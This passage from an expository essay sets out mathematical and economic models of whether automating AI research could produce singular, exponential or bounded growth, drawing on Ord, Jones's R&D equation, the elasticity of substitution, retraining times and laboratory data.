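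Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If a level of 100 rises by 50, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, it never passes 200, even if each generation takes half as long as the one before.

For the opposite failure, Ord uses generations that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and multiplies the level A by 2^A in each one. The sum of these durations has no limit, so the process has no singularity, even though the level grows very quickly. If the unit is a year and the level starts at 1, the first three generations raise it to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth ends after 25 months and raises it to a number with 620 digits.

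He contrasts this with a process whose durations are 1/n^1.01, which shrink very slightly faster, and whose gains are only 1/n. That process meets both conditions, so it is singular, but it takes about 100.6 years to reach infinity. Starting from 1, the level is about 70 after 50 years and about 517 after 100, and the remaining, unbounded growth happens in the last seven months.

The process without a singularity is far more worrying for anyone planning for the next few decades. Ord accepts that his classes describe behaviour at infinity and may not apply to a real process that stops earlier. The theorem is more useful for showing what to measure, which is the generation time. In a step-by-step model, the slope of the curve is the rise in each generation divided by the generation time, and it can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks to zero.

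### Proportional gains and missing dates

Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion describes growth from one generation to the next. Under his proportionality thesis, each generation can improve on the last by the same percentage, so intelligence eventually passes any finite level and meets Ord's boundlessness condition. But the thesis does not specify how long each generation takes.

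To get dates, suppose each generation multiplies the level by b and takes m times as long as the one before.

- If m is below 1, the level reaches infinity after T₁/(1−m).
- If m is 1, growth is exponential.
- If m is above 1, the level grows roughly like t to the power ln b/ln m.

With b = 1.1 and m = 2, that power is only 0.14, so growth is much slower than linear. With b = 2 and m = 1.1, the power is about 7.3. Proportional gains can therefore produce very slow growth, exponential growth or a singularity. It is hard to say in advance whether m is above or below 1, because a more capable system might need a longer training run but also do its research faster.

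### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum time

Ord uses a simplified version of Solomonoff's model that works like Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete by year 4.

If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so speed rises 32-fold in 3.875 years. The sixth would have taken about three weeks without the limit, but it and every later doubling take a month. From then on growth is exponential, at twelve doublings a year.

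In year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, it is 64 times its starting value in this one. It reaches about 262,000 times its starting value in year 5 and about a billion times in year 6. The minimum cycle time removes the singularity, but growth is still very fast. How fast depends heavily on the length of that minimum. If it were three months instead of one, speed in year 6 would be about 8,000 times its starting value.

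Ord expects something similar for AI. Progress would start as exponential growth at human speed, and the growth rate would rise as automation shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential. This assumes that each loop still adds a constant percentage. If each loop added only a constant amount, growth would become linear once the loop reached its minimum length.

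Solomonoff's own equations are continuous and have no such minimum. Sandberg works out how the time they take to reach infinity depends on spending, with computing power per dollar initially doubling every four years. If spending is high enough to add machines equal to the whole human community in the first year, they reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

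Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a loop in which each improvement comes after a random wait, and the average wait shrinks as the level rises. In one of their examples, every improvement doubles the level. The first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The level becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but in one run out of ten this happens before about 10 months or after about 32. That spread remains even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. In their model, randomness affects when the level becomes infinite but not whether it does. They present the figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

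### How much faster each generation must be

A singularity does not require speed to double with each generation. Hans Moravec looked for the smallest speed-up that still produces one. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth works n times as fast. The generations then take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation instead works n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years.

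For infinitely many generations to take a finite total time, the nth generation must be faster than the first by more than a factor of n·log(n)·log(log(n))…, where the product continues with further nested logarithms. A speed-up of n·log(n) is slightly too small, while n·(log(n))² is enough.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the equivalent boundary for differential equations by trial and error in Maple, a computer algebra program. He tried growth rates similar to A·log A and A·(log A)², and ended by wondering about the function with infinitely many nested logarithms as factors, which would be "barely faster than linear" yet on the edge of a singularity.

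The threshold is close to ordinary exponential growth. If the level A is the speed of the machines, a speed-up proportional to n gives exponential growth in calendar time, because the total time taken rises only with the logarithm of n. A speed-up proportional to n² gives hyperbolic growth with p = 1.5. In general, a speed-up of n^a corresponds to p = 2 − 1/a, which is the exponent for intelligence in Roth's model. The number of generations plays the same role here as accumulated research does in Roth's model, so Moravec's question about how speed rises with each generation is very nearly Roth's question about whether research has diminishing returns.

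An earlier version of Moravec's model, which Sandberg describes, adds the work of computers to that of a fixed number of people. Computing speed stays close to the trend that people would produce alone until shortly before the singularity, when it becomes infinite. If people alone would double computing speed every 18 months, it is only about 58 per cent above that trend roughly two years before the singularity.

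### Feedback that arrives late

A delayed differential equation keeps time continuous but lets the current rate of progress depend on an earlier level. In dA/dt = A(t−1)², for example, research always uses the systems of one time unit ago. If the level is 1 until t = 0, it reaches 2 at t = 1, 4.3 at t = 2 and 13.3 at t = 3. Without the delay, it would become infinite at t = 1. With the delay, the rate of progress during any unit of time depends only on levels from the unit before, which are finite, so one can calculate the curve one unit at a time and it always stays finite. As with separate generations, a singularity is possible only if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

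Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity from a widely used model of automated research. With the delay, the research workforce depends on the systems available some fixed time ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the systems' current level. Without it, the model has a singularity whenever the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, where λ is how strongly progress responds to research effort and β is how fast ideas get harder to find.

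Growth can still be very fast. For r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A grows from a thousand to a million in about 6.4 months and to a trillion in another 6.4.

In the Solomonoff example, a minimum doubling time led to exponential growth, but here growth stays super-exponential despite a minimum delay, because the percentage gain from each cycle keeps rising. A minimum delay per cycle always rules out the singularity, but growth slows to exponential only if the percentage gain per cycle also stops rising.

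The proof depends on all of the feedback passing through the delay, and Li and colleagues say that it doesn't cover a system with an additional, instantaneous channel. Nothing in AI research is instantaneous, but some improvements take effect very quickly, so a model with a single delay of several months may underestimate the speed of growth.

### The growth of a small lead

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a delay to study whether a lead grows or fades, and how quickly, after a developer gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

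Being further ahead makes the next improvements harder to find, which on its own would shrink the lead at a rate c. But the better system also makes research more productive, though only after a delay τ. Burtsev compares these two effects using a reproduction number R, by analogy with epidemics. The lead grows if R is above 1, because the feedback then outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if R is below 1.

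Let the lead grow at a rate g, so that it is proportional to e^(gt). One delay earlier, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). The balance of the two effects then gives

g + c = c·R·e^(−gτ).

If g is positive, the left side is greater than c, so R·e^(−gτ) must be greater than 1. It follows that

g < ln(R)/τ.

The lead can grow at most R-fold during each delay, however quickly the developer does research. If R = 2 and the delay is six months, the lead can at most double every six months.

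The table shows how the lead's doubling time depends on c for these values. In Burtsev's model, c rises with the overall pace of research, so adding researchers or computing power raises c.

| c, per year | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 7.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6.1 months |

Without a delay, speeding up research tenfold always makes the lead grow ten times as fast. With the delay, the first tenfold increase cuts the doubling time by more than half, but the next shortens it by only a month. After that, almost all further gains must come from shortening the cycle or raising R.

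The six-month delay is Burtsev's assumption about a plausible research cycle, and nobody has measured R. The limit also applies only to a small lead over an existing path of progress. Total capability could rise faster for a while for other reasons, such as a surge in spending. Burtsev also expects R to fall as a line of research has fewer improvements left to find, so it may not stay above 1.

### How long real cycles take

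AI development contains many loops that run at very different speeds. According to Ord, developing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while changing an agent's scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, takes seconds. A new chip design typically takes years to reach data centres. Improvements to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, take months to show results. Post-training can be quicker because it refines a model that already exists.

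An agent that rewrote its own scaffold once a minute could do so more than 500,000 times a year. Ord doubts that this would lead to large improvements while the model inside the scaffold stayed the same, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. In the terms of his theorem, the loop is very short but its gains are probably bounded. Pretraining has more room for gains, but its cycle is hard to shorten. A singularity would require the process as a whole to have both unbounded gains and cycles that can be shortened, and one very fast loop doesn't show that it has both.

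Fast loops could still accelerate the whole process if some of their improvements also shorten the slow loop of retraining. If each new model instead brings only a burst of quick improvements that runs out before the next model arrives, retraining sets the long-run pace.

### Can retraining time shrink?

The most direct treatment is Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note its publisher labels as rough. It estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months, while successive leading models came out one to two years apart. Suppose for simplicity that developers finish all their other work before training starts. If AI then did that other work instantly, the cycle would shrink to three months, four to eight times as fast as before. Any further speed-up would require shorter training runs.

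Forethought answers that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. When training becomes twice as efficient, they would normally train a more capable model with the same computation. They could instead train a model only as capable as the previous one, with half the computation and in half the time.

Retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. On the note's central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For retraining to keep up, developers must use one more doubling to halve the training time, so the pace of the whole cycle doubles after about six doublings.

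Adding up the series gives the delay from that extra doubling. If the pace doubles every five doublings, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, and all of them together last 7.7 times as long as the first. With six, the figures are 89 per cent and 9.2 times, so the series lasts about 19 per cent longer. Forethought likewise puts the delay at roughly 20 per cent. In its most aggressive scenario, the pace would double after every doubling without retraining and after every two with it. The series then lasts about 70 per cent longer, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

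If full automation arrives suddenly, retraining slows the explosion more than in the simple calculation, because training runs have had no time to shrink before it begins. Forethought also built a spreadsheet model of this case, in which AI takes over research while a training run still lasts 100 days and software efficiency would double about once a month. With mid-range parameter values, the model reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the initial training run lasts 30 days instead, the 16 months fall to 10.

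The spreadsheet model reaches infinity even with retraining. This is consistent with Ord's theorem because the model has no minimum cycle time. It treats retraining as a continuous process in which each new bit of computation improves the system at once. If every new system needed even one day of training before it could contribute, there would be no singularity.

Forethought's argument also depends on training being easy to divide among many chips, and Forethought says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it is not. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives reasons to take this problem seriously. Training runs and experiments include computations that must wait for the results of earlier ones. Faster chips would shorten this sequence, whereas adding more chips lets a developer run more experiments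 side by side without shortening it.

His comparison is to a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He does not regard this as a permanent limit, since an accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. But they would first need to build the simulator, and that research also has sequential steps.

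An efficiency gain therefore shortens training only if it reduces the number of sequential steps or the time each step takes. An algorithm that reaches the same performance in half as many steps can halve the training time, but one that needs just as many steps, with less work in each, may save no time. Forethought's calculation counts both as a doubling of efficiency, so it probably overstates how easily developers can trade efficiency for speed.

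Training time could fall far below three months before it reached a hard minimum, and nobody knows what that minimum is. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic checks of its answers.

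## Several inputs at once: researchers, computation and money

In most of the models so far, one quantity feeds back on itself. Until recently, though, people did nearly all AI research. Their number grew quickly, and they used more and more computation, which someone had to pay for. Economists have a standard equation for progress that depends on outside effort as well as on its own past results:

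dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

The equation goes back to Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). A is the stock of knowledge in models of a whole economy, and usually algorithmic efficiency in the AI versions. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and the constant δ scales the rate of progress. The crowding parameter λ is below 1 if people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's results, so doubling L less than doubles progress. The depletion parameter β has the same meaning as before.

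Jones wanted to correct an earlier theory by Paul Romer, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. In Romer's version, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so growth should accelerate as the research workforce grows. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. In his version, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows.

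### Constant and growing effort

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, g = δ·L^λ/A^β.

If L is constant, the returns exponent p is 1 − β, so A grows as t^(1/β) for any β above zero.

If L grows at a rate n, the top of the fraction grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Whenever g is below λn/β, the top grows faster and g rises. Whenever g is above it, g falls. Growth therefore settles at

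g = λn/β,

which is a constant rate, so A grows exponentially. No parameter has to take an exact value for this to happen, because the exponential growth in effort supplies what the feedback lacks.

As in Hoffman's discussion of recalcitrance, then, past exponential progress is not enough to determine p. Two fields with λ = 1 could both improve by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, but have different values of p. In the slow-depletion field, β is 0.5, p is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 5 per cent a year. In the fast-depletion field, β is 2, p is −1 and the number grows by 20 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing in both, the slow-depletion field would improve about 12-fold over the next 50 years and the fast-depletion field 3.3-fold, compared with 148-fold if the old trend had continued.

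In a later review, Jones explains that income per person depends on the number of researchers, because any number of people can use an idea at once and so each discovery raises everyone's income. The growth rate of income per person then depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and in the long run that number cannot grow faster than the population.

### The economists' case for slower growth

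A population cannot grow forever, so Jones's model predicts that percentage growth will eventually fall towards zero. Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, showed that this need not mean stagnation, although some economists had taken it to. They studied paths along which the growth rate falls by a percentage proportional to the growth rate itself, and called the constant of proportionality the damping coefficient. With constant research effort in Jones's equation, this coefficient is exactly β. If β = 0.5 and a field is growing at 10 per cent a year, its growth rate falls by about 5 per cent of its value in a year, to about 9.5 per cent. The level still rises without limit, and only an infinite damping coefficient gives complete stagnation.

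They also found that constant research effort is a strong assumption. In their model, a planner divides a constant population between research and manufacturing. If the planner gives future people less weight than present ones, at any constant discount rate, research eventually stops and everyone moves to manufacturing, because each further discovery brings too little benefit for the work it takes. In their example, research continues indefinitely only when the planner does not discount the future. Anyone who predicts polynomial growth from a fixed research budget is assuming that somebody will keep funding research as its percentage gains shrink.

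Groth and colleagues fitted their formula to post-war output per person in a sample of rich countries and found damping coefficients from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. The formula fitted very well, but they did not claim that it fitted better than a simple return to exponential growth. Germany's growth rate started at 12.4 per cent a year in 1951, so its high coefficient is presumably due in large part to the end of reconstruction.

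Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, has grown linearly, with changes of slope in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this with a Bayesian comparison. Their prior was weighted against the linear model, but the results still favoured it over the exponential one. Professional forecasts also fitted the linear model better.

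Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart at the rates typical of whole economies. A quantity that initially grows at 1.5 per cent a year reaches 2.9 times its starting level after 70 years if growth is exponential and 2.05 times if it is linear. A series of linear segments, each steeper than the last, can also look exponential over several centuries. The finding of linear growth is also hard to reconcile with Jones's equation, because research effort has risen over the same period and no constant β would keep growth linear indefinitely while effort grows exponentially. However, this evidence concerns whole economies, and AI software has improved at a very different pace.

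### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI systems take over the research completely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count the AI workforce as the number of copies that the available computation can run. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many copies. Research effort is then L = C·A, where C is computation, in units of what one copy needed when A was 1. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

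dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

With computation fixed, this is the familiar power law with

p = 1 + λ − β.

Automation adds λ to the exponent. When λ = 1, the exponent is 2 − β, as in Christiano's argument about multiplicative gains.

The two example fields show the same progress until an AI workforce takes over. Suppose that in each field this workforce is as productive as the human one it replaces, and that computation then stays fixed. The slow-depletion field has p = 1.5 and reaches infinity after 20 years. The fast-depletion field has p = 0, so it grows linearly and triples over the same period.

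Data on research effort would have distinguished the slow-depletion field from the fast-depletion field. When effort grows at rate n, the rate of progress g settles at λn/β, so g/n equals λ/β. This ratio is 10/5, or 2, in the slow-depletion field and 10/20, or 0.5, in the fast-depletion field. The formula p = 2 − h/g, from the discussion of recalcitrance, also assumes λ = 1.

The substitution L = C·A assumes that training and running a system become more efficient at the same rate. Modellers usually define A by the computation needed to train a system to a given level, but the size of the workforce depends on the computation needed to run one. A technique that halves the computation needed for training may not reduce the computation needed for running. The substitution also assumes that, apart from crowding, a thousand copies are worth a thousand researchers, and it leaves out any gain from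 each copy becoming more capable.

### Four thresholds that are one condition

Different authors write the condition for accelerating growth in different ways. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the process as a diagram in which each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the *total elasticity* is the sum of the strengths of all loops that run from efficiency back to its own rate of improvement. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a percentage growth rate that rises with A while all outside inputs stay fixed. This happens when the total elasticity is above 1.

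Their basic model has two loops. In the first, past discoveries directly affect the difficulty of new ones, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and the AI then improves algorithms. If capability is proportional to A and AI does all the research, this loop has an elasticity of λ. The two elasticities add up to p = 1 − β + λ.

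Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so each unit multiplies efficiency by the same factor. If that scale is the logarithm of A, the feedback has strength λ and the growing difficulty has strength β. His reproduction number R is then λ/β, which is the ratio r in the model that Li and colleagues studied with a delay.

| Threshold | In Jones's terms | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
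| Returns exponent above 1 | 1 + λ − β > 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ratio r above 1 | λ/β > 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total elasticity above 1 | (1 − β) + λ > 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reproduction number above 1 | λ/β > 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

For positive β, all four conditions reduce to λ > β. So modellers who quote different thresholds may agree completely, as long as the parameters are constant and nothing delays the feedback.

The four numbers are not interchangeable away from the threshold. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the ratio is still 2 but p is only 1.1. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, the model reaches infinity after 20 years in the first case and 100 years in the second. A ratio well above 1 shows that growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β.

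The growth condition is harder to meet when the self-improvement loop is incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into a product of three factors: λ/β, the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If a 10 per cent gain in capability adds only about 5 per cent to research effort, because people still do much of the work, the second factor is 0.5 and λ/β has to exceed 2. Burtsev uses a similar factor, the share of the potential boost that survives testing and reaches the next system. This share can be low for an AI that works without supervision, if most of its ideas fail in evaluation, and high for a team that includes many people.

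Automation can speed up progress even when it falls short of the threshold. If computation grows at a rate c while AI does the research, and β is greater than λ, growth settles at λc/(β − λ). In the fast-depletion field, increasing the number of human researchers by 20 per cent a year gave progress of 10 per cent a year. An AI workforce running on computation that grows by 20 per cent a year gives 20 per cent. The growth rate doubles, and growth then stays exponential, with p = 0 throughout. The acceleration is not self-sustaining, because it would end if computation stopped growing, but it would be easy to notice while it lasted.

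### Software, hardware and revenue

Available computation also grows as AI improves, because more capable AI earns money to buy chips and may help design better ones. Let S be software, H be hardware and Q = S^0.6·H^0.4 be capability, and suppose that software improves at a rate equal to Q.

If hardware stays fixed, the returns exponent for software is 0.6, so S grows as t^2.5 and capability as t^1.5. If S = H = 1 at t = 0, software reaches about 56 and capability about 11 by t = 10.

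If hardware also grows at a rate equal to Q, the two stay equal and both follow e^t, so capability at t = 10 is about 22,000. This happens because neither input limits the other any longer, not because either has become better at improving itself.

Even a weak response from hardware changes the class of growth. If hardware grows at only a hundredth of Q, growth still settles into an exponential, at about 16 per cent per unit of time instead of 100 per cent. If the exponents add to more than 1, say 0.6 and 0.5, growth becomes singular, although it would be only polynomial if either input were held fixed.

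*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this calculation to a network of research sectors, in which discoveries and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. The elasticities can be listed in a matrix, with a row for each input's rate of improvement and a column for each input that affects it. For the software and hardware above, both rows are (0.6, 0.4). Raising both inputs by 1 per cent therefore raises both rates of improvement by 1 per cent, so growth is exponential. With rows of (0.6, 0.5), the same step raises them by 1.1 per cent, so percentage growth rates rise.

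In a larger network, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue replaces p in the test, and acceleration is self-sustaining if it is above 1. This eigenvalue is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a mix of percentage increases while keeping their proportions the same. Burtsev applies the same mathematics to laboratories that learn from each other. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's advances, their joint reproduction number is 1.1. Small leads that would fade inside either laboratory alone would grow in the pair, so measurements at a single company could miss an acceleration across the field.

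Money enters as one more part of the network. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on computation and data grows in proportion to economic output, and they show that the condition then becomes a sum of three terms. The following values are only an illustration:

- The core feedback loop through algorithms contributes 0.6.
- More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys training computation and data, which make AI more capable. If 1 per cent more capability brings 0.3 per cent more revenue, and 1 per cent more of both purchases raises capability by 0.8 per cent, this adds 0.24.
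- Revenue also pays for research computation, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. If 1 per cent more of it speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5 per cent, capability is proportional to efficiency, and β is 0.8, this adds 0.3 × 0.5/0.8, or about 0.19.

The total is 1.03, just above the threshold, although every term is well below it. "Output" here can be a country's output or the revenue of one AI company, and the paper describes the company version as already under way. But money that investors put in ahead of revenue is an outside input, so an acceleration that depends on it would stop when they stopped investing.

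In the calibrated simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The sum above suggests why 5 per cent could matter, because a small addition can push a software loop that is already close to the threshold over it. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which nobody has observed. Elasticities also give no indication of how long a singularity would take, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main calibration partly because those loops are slower.

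### Substitutes, complements and the slowest part

In the example with S^0.6·H^0.4, enough software could always make up for fixed hardware, but this may not be true of research. A million AI researchers sharing one small cluster of chips would have far more ideas than they could test.

Economists describe such cases with the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. For AI labour L and experimental computation E, with γ as the weight on computation, effective research effort is

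F = [γ·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes E^γ·L^(1−γ), the same form as in the software and hardware example.

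The table shows research effort when computation stays at 1, γ is 0.5 and only labour grows.

| AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Limit | 2 | 512 | none | none |

Both columns with σ below 1 have a limit, but it is 2 in one and 512 in the other. So even if labour and computation are complements, the shortage may not have much effect soon. Over a hundredfold increase in labour, σ = 0.9 and σ = 1 give similar results.

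The column for σ = 0.5 follows Amdahl's law from computer engineering. Suppose a tenth of the time in a research project goes to steps that AI cannot speed up. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole project runs 5.3 times faster, and if AI does it a hundred times faster, the project runs 9.2 times faster. The speed-up cannot exceed 10, or 1/s in general, where s is the share of time that AI cannot reduce.

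That limit rises if AI learns to do more of the work. Cutting the share that AI does not do from a tenth to a twentieth doubles the maximum speed-up, and halving it every year would double the maximum every year. For similar reasons, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) also makes the effect of AI on a field depend on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A forecast based on only one of these factors, such as a benchmark score for coding, leaves out most of what determines the pace of research.

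### What complements do to the growth curve

Whitfill and Wu work out when growth becomes explosive if AI labour grows with A while computation stays fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)·λ has to exceed β, because only labour's part of research grows.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that each percentage gain makes the next one easier to find.

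They think a negative β is fairly implausible, since a constant team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. So if labour and computation are complements, a software-only explosion probably doesn't happen, however high λ is.

Growth continues in that case. Once extra AI labour adds almost nothing, effective research effort is nearly constant, and Jones's equation then gives growth like t^(1/β). An unlimited supply of AI researchers with fixed computation eventually follows the same kind of curve as a human team of fixed size, but further along.

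Growth can accelerate for a while before fixed computation limits it. If λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, with equal weights, computation fixed at 1 and AI labour equal to A, the local returns exponent is 0.5 + 1/(1 + A). It falls from nearly 1.5 when labour is scarce to 0.5 when it is plentiful. If A starts at 0.01 and initially grows by 20 per cent a year, a forecaster who measured the exponent at that point and extended the curve would predict that A becomes infinite in about ten years.

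In year 10 the level is in fact 110 times its starting value and growing at about 100 per cent a year, its peak rate. By year 20 growth has fallen below 20 per cent a year, although the level is about 10,000 times its starting value. The forecaster would have been badly wrong about the singularity, although growth did accelerate for the first decade. The acceleration a real laboratory could expect depends on how far it is from the point where computation becomes the scarcer input.

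### Evidence from four laboratories

The value of σ is therefore crucial, and experts disagree about it. With more time, researchers could design and choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, which would make labour a substitute for computation. But an idea about large models may eventually need a test on a large model.

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ from how the companies responded to changes in relative prices. When computation becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will shift strongly towards computation. If wages double relative to the price of computation, σ is 2 if computation per employee rises fourfold and close to zero if it hardly changes.

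The baseline model's estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and computation strong substitutes in that model. The price of computation fell steeply relative to wages over the period, and the laboratories increased their computation per employee even more steeply.

The second model counts experiments instead of raw computation. The largest AI models grew so much over the decade that an experiment near their scale used far more computation in 2024 than in 2014. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. But wages made up a shrinking share of costs, so the laboratories kept paying for experiments instead of replacing them with researchers. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

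The same 27 yearly observations support either a possible explosion or none, depending on what counts as the input. The baseline model uses better data, as the authors point out. But if it were correct, adding the scale of the largest models to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. That seems a fair reason to distrust the baseline, though a weaker reason to trust the alternative.

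The data on research computation are the weakest part of the analysis. Both estimates rely on one press report, according to which OpenAI in 2024 spent a third as much on research computation as on training, and apply that fraction to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's computation for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the fraction would not affect the results if the true fraction had stayed constant, because the method uses only relative changes. If the true fraction changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second would be affected more, because using a constant fraction amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

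Even with better records, the laboratories' choices would show only how well researchers and computation replaced each other at the proportions of the past decade. An explosion would multiply labour many thousandfold while computation stood still, and using the CES function means assuming that σ is the same there. AI researchers might also be better than people at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were good enough, the same computation would allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but hold it constant. If it rose with AI capability, computation would become less of a bottleneck as the AI workforce grew.

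### Growth spurts

Computation is only one possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also list high-quality data, and human labour if AI lacks the judgement to choose research directions. They describe a further bottleneck in the software, which could arise even with unlimited chips.

Suppose a system needs two algorithms, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that the computation they use adds up. Overall efficiency A then follows from

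1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

AI can improve only the second algorithm. If both algorithms start with an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency A is 0.5. Raising the second algorithm's efficiency, A₂, tenfold increases A to 0.91, and raising it a hundredfold increases A to 0.99. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.09 and then to 0.01, so the feedback loop through A₂ weakens toward zero, however good AI becomes at improving the second algorithm.

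The paper calls the result a growth spurt. While the second algorithm still uses much of the computation, the total elasticity can be above 1, in which case progress accelerates. Once the first algorithm, A₁, uses nearly all of the computation, overall progress slows to the rate at which people improve A₁. If people make A₁ 20 per cent more efficient each year, growth before and after the spurt could be 20 per cent a year, and the spurt would add one extra doubling.

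The spurt would add far more if the second algorithm used most of the computation at the start. If that algorithm used 99 per cent of the total, the spurt could raise efficiency a hundredfold. Most observers would call that an explosion while it lasted, and its early stages would look the same as the start of an unlimited acceleration. A spurt also continues if AI becomes able to improve the first algorithm before improvements to the second run out.

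Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It takes little time to find out whether a change makes an existing model run faster, or whether a new way of prompting it gets better answers. A new architecture is much harder to check because someone has to train a model with it. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm gain most from AI assistance. A large speed-up in the easily checked kinds would be weak evidence of lasting acceleration if architectures were still improving at the old pace.

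## Ceilings: models in which growth levels off

A shortage of computation or human labour can slow growth greatly without stopping it. Capability levels off only if the growth model contains a ceiling, and diminishing returns alone do not create one.

### Shrinking gains

If successive generations gain 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20. If they gain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 points and so on, the total has no limit, although each gain is smaller than the last. Mathematicians call the first series convergent and the second divergent. The divergent series grows slowly, taking 12,367 generations to gain 10 points and about 272 million to gain 20.

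It may be impossible to tell from the early terms of a series whether its total has a limit. If the nth gain is 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, the total stays below 100.6. After a thousand generations it is 7.25, compared with 7.49 for the 1/n series, which grows without limit.

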